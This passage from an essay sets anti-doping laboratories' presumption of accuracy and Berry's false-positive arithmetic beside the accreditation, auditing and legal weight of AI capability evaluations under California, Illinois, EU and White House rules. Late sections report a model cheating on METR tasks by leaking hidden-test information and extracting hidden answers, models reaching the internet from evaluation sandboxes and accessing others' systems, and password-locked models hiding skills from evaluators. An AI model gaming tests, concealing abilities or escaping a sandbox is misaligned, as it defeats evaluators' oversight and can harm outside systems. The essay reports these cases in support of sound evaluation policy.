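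The Rio laboratory reported a diuretic and tamoxifen, which can help with the side effects of steroids, in early 2013 samples from Deco, a footballer who had played for Portugal. Associated Press' *Deco doping ban scrapped due to Rio lab's errors* (2014) reported that he received a one-year ban that September, a month after WADA had suspended the laboratory. The case collapsed when the Lausanne laboratory retested his samples after the ban. A settlement at CAS annulled the ban in May 2014, after he had retired.

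Deco's retest is weaker evidence of a laboratory mistake than Solberg's. Martial Saugy, director of the Lausanne laboratory, noted that the samples had arrived in an "unusual container" and that nobody could guarantee the chain of custody. He recommended that WADA investigate the reliability of Rio's results. CAS ruled only that it "could not be established" that Deco had committed a violation.

### Bol: experts who disagreed

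Bol's case concerned erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. Synthetic EPO carries slightly different sugar chains from the natural hormone. The laboratory places a urine extract on a gel and applies an electric field, which moves the different forms to different positions. An analyst then examines an image of the resulting dark bands and judges from their position and shape whether synthetic EPO is present, which can be hard when a band is faint or smeared.

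Bol's lawyers, Global Sports Advocates, write in *Sport Integrity Australia's Mishandling of Peter Bol's Case* that he gave the sample on 11 October 2022. In January 2023 he learned that the A sample had tested positive, and Athletics Australia had to suspend him provisionally. In February the B sample produced an "atypical finding", which did not confirm the A result, so the Code required the suspension to end. Sport Integrity Australia, the national anti-doping agency, pointed out in its *Statement on the Peter Bol matter* that an atypical finding is not a negative one, and it kept the investigation open.

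Sport Integrity Australia then asked a different accredited laboratory and a different WADA-recognised expert to examine the samples. In its closing statement, the agency reported "varying expert opinions" on whether the sample was positive or negative. The A sample ended up negative, and the agency dropped the case on 1 August. Bol's suspension had ended months earlier, but a statement in Racing and Sports' *Peter Bol 'exonerated' as anti-doping case is dropped* (2023) described him as trapped in a "damaging no-man's land for the last seven months". His lawyers also complained that somebody had leaked the A result.

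Bol told reporters that the result was "a false positive like I have said all along", according to The New Daily's *Peter Bol 'exonerated' as anti-doping case is dropped* (2023). The agency said only that it had decided not to pursue a violation for this sample, and that WADA accepted that the agency had followed the Code throughout. WADA announced a review of how laboratories and experts assess EPO results. According to ESPN, Athletics Australia called Bol innocent and said the case raised "several serious questions" about EPO analysis in accredited laboratories.

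### A wrong measurement and a disputed reading

Solberg's case looks like a laboratory mistake. If two laboratories run isotope tests on the same steroids in the same urine and get clearly different numbers, at least one of them is wrong. WADA stopped the Rio laboratory's isotope testing and required corrections, which suggests that the Rio laboratory made the mistake.

The evidence about Bol doesn't show that anybody mishandled his urine or ran the gel incorrectly. Two competent people can disagree about whether a band in the same image extends far enough to count as synthetic EPO. The agency did not disclose in its statement whether the second laboratory ran new gels or only reread the existing images, so the experts may have disagreed partly because they saw different images. Bol's lawyers also denied that the testing had complied with WADA's standards, but the agency closed the case because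 the experts disagreed.

WADA already had a safeguard against relying on one person's judgement. Before a laboratory can report a positive or atypical result for synthetic EPO, it must get a second opinion from a member of WADA's EPO working group. The result that led to Bol's suspension should therefore have had the support of both the laboratory and an outside specialist, but a later examination still produced a negative result.

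In an earlier case, the accredited laboratory in Rome reported CERA, a long-acting form of EPO, in both samples from the Norwegian race walker Erik Tysse in 2010. Françoise Lasne of the Paris laboratory gave a second opinion confirming the analysis, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2353*. Waaler and colleagues objected in *Can we trust doping tests?* (2011) that both samples had tested positive only after repeated analyses, and that anti-doping bodies paid too little attention to the risk of condemning an innocent athlete. *Doping analysis on solid ground* (2012) defended the analysis.

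Lasne's agreement supports the finding, but how strongly depends on how she reached it. An expert who reads an image without knowing the laboratory's conclusion is a more independent check than one asked to confirm a positive. If the laboratory sends only the clearest of several gels, even an expert who doesn't know its conclusion may not see the reason for doubt.

The presumption would have mattered less to Bol than to Solberg. Bol's B sample had not confirmed his A sample, so even without the further analysis, the agency could not have proved the presence of EPO from those two results. The further analysis mainly helped to end an investigation that an atypical result had left open.

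Bol would have had a much harder case to defend if the first readers had also called his B sample positive. A debatable reading departs from the ISL only if it breaks a written criterion, so Article 3.2.2 would probably not have shifted the burden of proof. His best argument would have been that a panel can't be comfortably satisfied when qualified experts disagree. He would have needed an expert willing to disagree in public, and the Landis hearings showed how hard it is for an athlete to get such testimony from someone in WADA's own laboratories.

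### Berry's eight chances for a false positive

In 2008, the statistician Donald Berry asked in *Nature* how often the test used to convict Landis would come back positive for a clean rider. He argued that nobody could properly interpret Landis's positive result without a published error rate. He also pointed out that each test gives a clean athlete another chance of a false positive. Landis had given eight urine samples during the Tour.

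If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a clean rider, it has a 95% chance of correctly clearing him. If the eight tests are independent, the chance that all of them clear him is 0.95 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 66%. That leaves about a 34% chance of at least one false positive. Berry assumed the 5% for illustration. With other rates, the same calculation gives:

| Assumed false positive rate per test | At least one false positive in eight independent tests | Expected false positives in 10,000 tests of clean athletes |
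|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 500 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1 |

The lowest rate in the table is WADA's target for growth hormone. The 12 positives in more than 10,000 growth hormone tests rule out a 5% error rate for that test, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate of the isotope test, which works differently.

The survey that Faber used against the T/E ratio gives a rough check on Berry's 5%. Follow-up, in which isotope tests played a main part, had confirmed only 3 of the 955 findings with ratios between 4 and 6. If the isotope test wrongly flagged 5% of clean samples, running it on all 955 would have produced about 48 confirmations even if every athlete was clean. At that rate, three confirmations would be expected only if the laboratories had tested about 60 of the samples. This is possible, because some laboratories had no isotope instrument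 and some results never came back, but the figures suggest a rate below 5%.

They don't establish the rate for Landis's laboratory, which, if Campbell was right, used a looser criterion than the Los Angeles laboratory did. Berry's question is therefore still a good one, even if his illustrative figure was too high.

### How independence changes the sum

Berry's 34% also assumes that errors on different days are independent. But a rider with an unusual metabolism might produce a false positive every time, while other clean riders never do. If 5% of clean riders were like that and nothing else caused errors, the chance of at least one false positive in eight tests would be 5%, the same as in one test.

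The laboratory also seems to have run the isotope test on only one of Landis's eight samples in 2006, because the other seven had passed the T/E test. A clean rider would therefore have had eight chances to fail the T/E test, but would then have had to fail the isotope test too. If each test wrongly flagged 5% of clean samples and the errors were independent, a clean rider would have a 0.25% chance of failing both tests on a given day, and about a 2% chance of doing so on at least one of eight days.

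Random error is a poor explanation for the later isotope tests. When the laboratory tested the other seven B samples in 2007, four were positive. If each test had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, four or more false positives in seven tests would happen about once in 5,000 times. Testosterone use would explain the results much better, but so would a persistent fault in the laboratory.

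WADA's system also addresses Berry's criticism by testing a B sample. A clean athlete has to test positive twice for a false finding to stand, and if each analysis has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time. The B sample protects well against an accident with the first sample. But if the laboratory has calibrated its instrument wrongly, the second analysis may repeat the mistake, and the chance of two false positives rises towards 5%.

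The Rio laboratory reported both of Solberg's samples as positive, but the Cologne laboratory contradicted it. Multiplying the error rates of the two positive tests would have badly overstated the evidence against him.

### What is known about false positives

As of October 2026, WADA's accredited laboratories appear to have no published overall false positive rate. Some methods have their own figures, such as the design target for the growth hormone test. The public evidence about the laboratories consists mostly of individual cases and suspensions.

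Degun reports in *Rio WADA lab under investigation following false positive test* that WADA had 36 accredited laboratories in 2011 and had sanctioned three since June 2010. One was the laboratory in Ankara, which lost its accreditation after falsely accusing the basketball player Diana Taurasi of using a stimulant. The other two, in Malaysia and Tunisia, had unspecified failings. These numbers can't give an error rate for athletes' samples, because a laboratory may lose its accreditation over one mistake, many mistakes, or a breach that never affected a result.

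The same problem applies to isotope testing. In November 2012, WADA suspended the Bangkok laboratory from using the method (WADA, 2012). It later confirmed a six-month suspension for the same method in Stockholm, after finding that the laboratory had not conformed to the ISL (WADA, 2018). These suspensions show that inspectors can find a serious fault in a method at an accredited laboratory, though they don't establish that a clean athlete tested positive.

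Rio's later history shows how little outsiders may learn about why a laboratory was suspended. WADA revoked the laboratory's accreditation in 2013 for "repeated failures" to meet its standards and restored it in 2015, the Associated Press reported. WADA then suspended the accreditation in June 2016, weeks before the Rio Olympics. In *Global Doping Agency Suspends Rio Lab Weeks Before Olympics* (2016), Reuters cited an unnamed source who said that technical errors leading to false positives were the likely cause, but could not say whether they had occurred in athletes' tests or while staff were calibrating the equipment. Around the Rings' *Rio Doping Lab Wins Accreditation for Olympics* (2016) also attributed the suspension to false positives. WADA restored the accreditation within a month, and Chemistry World noted that nobody had revealed the reason for the suspension.

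The laboratory had analysed about 2,000 samples that year. Two false positives would be a rate of 0.1% and 20 would be 1%, a difference that would matter a great deal to an athlete the laboratory had reported. Outsiders did not know how many false positives there were, or even have confirmation that any came from athletes, so they could not tell which rate was closer to the truth.

The known cases probably undercount false positives. Solberg's became public because FIVB's experts distrusted the paperwork and FIVB listened to them. If a false positive comes with tidy records, the organisation has less reason to order another analysis, and the athlete may accept a ban to avoid the cost of a hearing.

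WADA's proficiency programme could provide part of the missing evidence, since WADA knows what is in the samples it sends. But most of them come from people who have taken a prohibited substance, so they mainly test whether a laboratory misses doping. To measure the false-positive rate, WADA would need to send many clean samples that looked like routine ones. If about 3,000 of these produced no false positives, WADA could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%.

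Retesting would show what share of reported positives are wrong. WADA could choose positives at random and send part of each sample to another laboratory that did not know the first result. For EPO, it could also send the same images to several experts and publish how often they disagreed. Random selection is important because organisations now tend to retest the cases they already doubt, and the failure rate in those cases is a poor guide to the rate in the rest.

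## Who accredits AI evaluators, and what legal weight their findings carry

Anti-doping laboratories earn the presumption of compliance through inspections and blind samples. As of December 2026, no organisation appears to inspect or test evaluators of advanced AI models in a similar way. California has told a state agency to publish criteria for approving evaluators by 2028. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire auditors from 2028, but the auditors will not need accreditation. For now, a court or regulator that receives an evaluator's report must judge for itself whether the evaluator is competent.

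### Standards written for other work

Doping laboratories must meet ISO/IEC 17025 as well as the ISL. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing of any kind, so an AI evaluator could in principle seek accreditation under it. An accreditation body approves a laboratory for particular tests. For each test, the evaluator would have to show that the method suits its purpose, estimate the uncertainty of the result, and monitor its own performance, where possible by comparing results with other laboratories.

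This is hard for tests of what a model can do. A laboratory can buy a testosterone solution of known concentration, but nobody sells a model with a known ability to carry out cyberattacks. The result also depends on the harness (the software, tools and settings through which the evaluator runs the model) and on how hard the evaluator works to get the model to perform well. Two competent evaluators can therefore get different results from the same model.

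Researchers can still test evaluators' competence by training a model to hide a skill until the user types a password, then checking whether evaluators without the password can find it. This test would work much like WADA's blind samples, but no accreditation scheme appears to use it.

A newer standard that does concern AI, ISO/IEC 42006, dates from 2025. It sets requirements for firms that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI, against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate is evidence that a developer has an orderly process for assessing risks. But the certifier does not have to test the model, so a certified developer could still badly underestimate it. By contrast, the French auditor whose silence carried so much weight in the Landis appeal had watched an analyst working on urine.

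### The organisations that test models now

The British government's AI Security Institute tests models under agreements with their developers. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also depends on agreements. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Government institutes do not need developers' fees and can draw on national security expertise, which are reasons to take their findings seriously. But neither institute has to pass an outside test of its methods.

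METR, a non-profit in California and one of the best-known private evaluators, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete and publishes its methods. It appears to hold no accreditation for this work. Publication serves some of the same purposes as accreditation, and in one way it is better, because other researchers can find mistakes in a published method but can learn little from a certificate. Publication also counted in favour of the growth hormone test in Veerpalu's case. But publishing a good method does not prove that the evaluator followed it on a particular day.

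### California's register and its approved evaluators

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. The first creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that only measures a model's abilities might therefore not have to register, unless the measurement is part of checking those controls.

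To register, an auditor must list any accreditations it holds, but it doesn't need to have any. It must also name the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or valid. The auditor itself must ensure that its staff are competent. It must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and where none exist it can largely use its own judgement. The agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it.

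The law sets easier terms for licensed accountants, deeming them to satisfy its rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's own standards. Those standards include a duty to be competent for the job, but an accountancy licence is poor evidence that somebody can tell whether a model has an ability that it doesn't show in tests.

The second law, SB 813, is closer to accreditation. By 1 January 2028 the same agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider at least an applicant's technical staff, independence, handling of conflicts of interest and way of assessing risk. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that take account of poor documentation and cybersecurity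 lapses. Cybersecurity matters more in testing AI models than in testing urine samples. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other people's systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

An applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, whereas WADA sets detailed requirements that every laboratory must follow. Under an earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, a new commission would have set minimum and advanced standards for AI auditors. The enacted law only requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards. It later refers to a "standard identified under this chapter", but no provision requires anyone to write one.

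The law also does not require the agency to test applicants by having them evaluate models with known abilities. The agency could add this requirement, since the statutory list of criteria is a minimum. It would be the most useful addition, because without it designation will depend on documents and staff qualifications, and WADA doesn't accredit a laboratory on those alone.

### The presumption that SB 813 lost

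SB 813 originally offered developers much stronger protection. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the state's attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models. In the first version, certification was an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A developer whose model was certified at the time of the injury could have used this defence to defeat the claim, even if the injured person had evidence of carelessness.

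An amendment turned the defence into a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. An injured person could then have rebutted the presumption with evidence, such as emails showing that the developer ignored a warning. In an ordinary negligence case the injured person already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption might have added less than it seems to. It would mainly have required the court to give the certificate weight, however superficial the evaluation behind it.

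Neither provision survived. The legislature dropped the presumption when it replaced the certification scheme with a proposed state commission. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) analyzes that version, dated January 2026, and lists a group called Fathom as the bill's source. Later amendments removed the commission too.

As enacted, the law provides that the performance of an audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This favours neither side in advance, since a developer can cite an audit to argue that it took care, and an injured person can answer that the auditor looked at the wrong things. The wording is slightly odd because it refers to the performance of an audit and not to its findings. Read literally, it would make a failed audit as relevant as a passed one, though a court would surely want to know the result.

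Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, presented it as a first-in-the-nation framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The framework is for choosing evaluators, and it gives their findings very little legal force. Nobody has to use an approved organisation, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

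### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own rules

Illinois made audits compulsory for frontier AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state unique because the California and New York laws on these developers don't require audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from developers' own disclosures to independent verification.

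The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Such risks include a model helping with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. From 1 January 2028, these developers must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

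The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The act specifies no accreditation, test or list of approved firms, and the developer chooses the auditor. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois duty begins, so developers may well pick their first auditors before California has designated anyone.

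A more serious limit is that the developer defines the capability thresholds in its own framework, and the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's requirements. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous only if it can shut down a national power grid unaided, and tests honestly against that threshold. The auditor could report full compliance even if the model can already shut down a hospital. A doping laboratory cannot choose its own decision limit in this way. However, the framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so the developer could have less discretion over the threshold as those standards develop.

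The act also does not require the auditor to repeat any test on the model. It guarantees access to all reasonably necessary "materials", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but does not specify whether the model itself counts. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove materials, restrict note-taking, and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The Paris laboratory offered Landis's expert similar terms for its raw data, and his lawyers had to fight for more. Restrictions on notes are easier to justify for model weights, the numbers that make a model work, than for test results, because a thief who copied the weights would have the model.

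Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act appears to let the developer keep the redactions even when officials ask for the report, although another section protects unredacted reports that officials hold from public disclosure. Officials may therefore have to argue for access to the most important passages.

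The section on audits attaches no presumption to the report, so a developer can still be charged after a clean one. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An adverse report does not prove a violation, though it would probably be the attorney general's best evidence.

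Another provision treats a developer as complying if it meets an equivalent federal rule that Illinois has designated. The federal rule must require audits at least as strict as those in the Illinois act. This provision does not create a presumption either, because the developer must actually meet the federal rule and violates the Illinois act if it doesn't. MLex (2026) reported in September that AI companies and Newsom were both calling for national standards, but that federal legislation had stalled.

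### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed his company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could see things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as test runs that staff repeated and overwrote, as the analysts did in the Landis case. But an embedded evaluator works at the developer's invitation, and may find it awkward to accuse people they work alongside.

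On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards themselves.

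Under the AI accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls and monitoring are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so this audit has the same weakness as the Illinois one. The accord leaves open that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

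Officials and the companies set some dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Its board committee will "aim" to meet by then to review compliance. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. This may be harmless if the auditors help write the standards, but they would then be partly auditing their own work, which California's register law forbids for covered audits. None of the reported dates applies to embedded evaluators.

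### Independence, access and payment

The developers that signed the accord accept outside checks in principle. Mark Zuckerberg called the commitments a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Business groups have resisted compulsory schemes. Citizen Portal reported that, at a hearing on an earlier version of the California register, the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it as "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors. The Chamber feared that a register without them would lead to questionable audits and distrust.

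The Chamber had an interest in defeating the bill, but it was right that standards were missing, and the enacted law still leaves most of them to the auditors. The same lack of standards makes favourable audits unreliable, so the Chamber's argument also works against any developer that wants courts to trust one.

The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to financial audits and argued that businesses could not work without audited accounts. Financial auditors are a useful precedent because their clients pay them too. But they apply accounting rules that their clients did not write, and regulators now inspect their work, though the rules did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's misleading accounts.

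Both California laws and the Illinois act allow the audited company to pay its auditor. SB 813 and the Illinois act also forbid any payment that depends on the result. Even so, an auditor that reports a dangerous ability this year may not get the contract next year, and other developers will notice. Anti-doping laboratories have the opposite incentive, because the bodies that prosecute athletes order and pay for much of the laboratories' testing. Illinois could make auditors less dependent on developers by having the state assign them and pay them from a common fund, but its act lets the developer choose the auditor.

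METR does not accept money from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on developers because it cannot test an unreleased model without their permission. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of its other published reports. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but readers still cannot tell what the report might have said without OpenAI's review.

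California's register law deals sensibly with part of this problem. An auditor's report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in its access or evidence. The auditor must also give the company the documentation needed to show the basis of the results, and keep its records for ten years. A developer disputing a covered audit would therefore start with better documentation than most athletes get. The law is weaker on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version barred this for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted text bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

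### Presumptions in the EU's AI Act

Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act contains the clearest presumption in a developer's favour. A developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. The article applies to general-purpose models as well as to "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to be in force yet, so frontier developers cannot use the presumption. Until then, they can rely on an official code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but following the code does not create the same presumption under the act.

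The act also has a form of accreditation, in which national authorities designate "notified bodies" to assess certain high-risk systems and issue certificates. Under Article 32, a body that meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to satisfy the act's requirements for notified bodies. This presumption concerns the body's organisation, not whether it carried out a particular assessment correctly. Notified bodies also do not certify frontier models.

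Article 51 contains a presumption that works against developers. If a developer uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a general-purpose model, the act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer takes on extra duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risks, but it has to substantiate the argument, and the Commission can reject it. The presumption needs no evaluator because it rests on the amount of computation, which is much easier to measure than capabilities but is only a rough guide to them.

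The Commission can also test a general-purpose model itself under Article 92, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. An independent scientific panel can prompt such a test by sending a "qualified alert" under Article 90 when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel must give reasons for the alert, which starts an inquiry but does not establish that the developer broke the rules.

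Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer would have strong reason to dispute an unfavourable evaluation. The act does not presume that the evaluators did their work properly. A developer could therefore challenge their methods without first having to prove, as an athlete must with a laboratory, that they broke a written rule.

### Whom a presumption favours

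In anti-doping, arbitrators presume that the *tester* followed the rules, which supports a finding against the athlete. The presumption in Article 40 instead protects the *tested party*, because the regulator presumes that this party followed the rules. None of the AI provisions contains a direct equivalent of the doping rule, which would require a developer disputing an adverse finding to show first that the evaluator departed from the rules.

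| Rule | Effect of the finding, certificate or measurement | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| World Anti-Doping Code, Article 3.2.2 | Panel presumes that the laboratory followed the ISL | The organisation bringing the charge |
| EU AI Act, Article 40 | Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance | Developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training computation above a fixed amount creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities | Regulator |
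| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission's evaluation is evidence, with no presumption | Neither |
| SB 813, early versions | Certificate was a defence, then created a presumption of reasonable care | Developer |
| SB 813, as enacted | Audit is relevant but not conclusive | Neither |
| Illinois act, section on audits | Auditor reports on compliance, with no presumption | Neither |
| White House accord | No legal effect | Neither |

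Whether the law presumes adverse findings or clean results correct determines who suffers from the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator tests 100 models, 10 of which have a dangerous ability. It detects the ability in 8 of them, misses it in 2, and wrongly reports it in 3 of the 90 safe models. If the law presumes adverse findings correct, the developers of the three wrongly reported models have to find the fault in the evaluator's work or hold back a safe model. If the law presumes clean results correct, the two missed models get legal protection, and the people they might harm have to find the fault.

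In this example, clean results are right more often than adverse findings (87 of 89, compared with 8 of 11), mostly because dangerous models are rare. An evaluator that tested nothing and passed all 100 models would be right 90% of the time.

Clean results are also harder to check. An evaluator can keep the record of a model breaking into a test network and let others repeat the attempt, but if the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have used a poor harness or stopped too early. Anti-doping bodies do not presume that an athlete who passes a test is clean, and USADA had Landis's other samples tested again. A presumption based on a clean capability test would legally protect the results that depend most on the evaluator's skill and effort, and nobody yet accredits evaluators for either.

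The effect of a presumption also depends on how well the side it works against can rebut it. The Commission could contest a presumption in a developer's favour under Article 40, because it can demand documents and run its own tests. A person suing under the early versions of SB 813 would have had less money and expertise, but a civil court can order a company to hand over documents. The first Landis panel ordered only partial disclosure. A developer facing an adverse finding would be better placed than either the Commission or that person, because it has the model and can rerun the evaluator's test as often as it likes, if the evaluator discloses enough about how it ran the test.

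## A disputed AI capability finding, worked through the rule

In June 2026, METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the model had cheated in some runs and the estimate depended on how those runs were treated. It was about 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, about 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes (METR, 2026). METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

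No law attached consequences to the number. If one had, and OpenAI had disputed the result, a court would have had to decide whether the evaluator had broken a rule or the rule itself was bad, much as arbitrators did for Landis and Veerpalu.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The measure, called the "50% time horizon", comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR researchers. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model with a 12-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person would, so a 12-hour horizon does not necessarily mean that it works by itself for 12 hours.

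METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For the others it relies mainly on experts' estimates. The model then tries each task several times, METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and a program fits this curve to the results:

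p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

For recent models the curve is fairly flat. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, roughly what METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply, a model would complete 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. If it instead completed 60% of the 24-hour tasks, with the same β, its horizon would be about 47 hours. A change in how METR scores a few long tasks can therefore multiply the estimated horizon.

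METR also has few long tasks. METR (2026) noted in March that none takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A horizon of 71 or 270 hours comes mostly from extending the curve past the data. WADA had a similar problem when it estimated a 1-in-10,000 ratio from 48 men.

### Three ways to count a cheating run

METR considers it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR looks for cheating by searching the runs for keywords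 and checking them by hand and with language models. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. This makes sense if the aim is to measure whether a model can do the work it claims to have done, but the figure is probably too low, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success probably gives too high a figure, because a model that steals the answer to a 20-hour programming task has not shown that it can do 20 hours of programming, although stealing the answer may be a dangerous skill in itself. Discarding the cheating runs avoids both assumptions, but it leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the resulting estimate of 71 hours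 has an interval from 13 to 11,400.

METR therefore looked at benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and at the general trend in AI. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and did not reach OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a sensible response to an unclear test, but the conclusion depends partly on the developer's figures.

### A law with a 24-hour threshold

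The law, threshold and dispute in this example are invented. A law requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. An evaluator with METR's data discards the cheating runs and reports 71 hours. The developer says the right figure is 11.3 hours and contests the finding under a rule copied from Article 3.2.2 of the Code. The regulator takes the place of the anti-doping organisation, and the evaluator that of the laboratory.

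The developer first has to prove a departure from a written standard. METR publishes its code, its data and a description of its method, but a description of what an evaluator usually does is not a binding rule. METR's documents also differ on small points, such as the typical number of attempts per task, which the March analysis gives as eight and the results page as six. This is harmless in research, where METR can change its practice as it learns, but in a hearing nobody could say whether an evaluator that made six attempts had broken a rule.

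If the law has adopted no standard, the developer loses at this step, as Landis did on several points where WADA had written only in general terms. If the law requires evaluators to count cheating as failure, the developer can easily prove a departure, because the evaluator discarded those runs. The departure could also have caused the finding, since the required method gives a horizon of only 11.3 hours. The burden then shifts to the regulator to prove that the horizon would have been above 24 hours anyway, and it would almost certainly fail for the same reason.

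The law might instead require evaluators to count cheating as success, because legislators worry about models that break the rules of a test. The evaluator would then report more than 270 hours. The developer could still object that cheating shows nothing about its model's programming ability, but that is an objection to the method the law requires, and the evaluator followed it. The presumption of compliance therefore stands, and the developer loses. The same runs could clear the model or condemn it, depending on which standard the law sets.

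### Which other mistakes could change the result

Most other faults would matter only if the reported horizon were fairly close to 24 hours. METR's March analysis includes estimates of how much several changes would lower the horizons of recent models:

| Change to the calculation | Reduction in the horizon | Highest reported horizon it could bring down to 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting program | Up to 20% | 30 hours |
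| Using a different but reasonable curve | Up to 35% | 37 hours |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, much less for most models | 40 hours |
| Allowing for errors in the human task times | About 30%, but possibly 60% | 34 hours, or possibly 60 |

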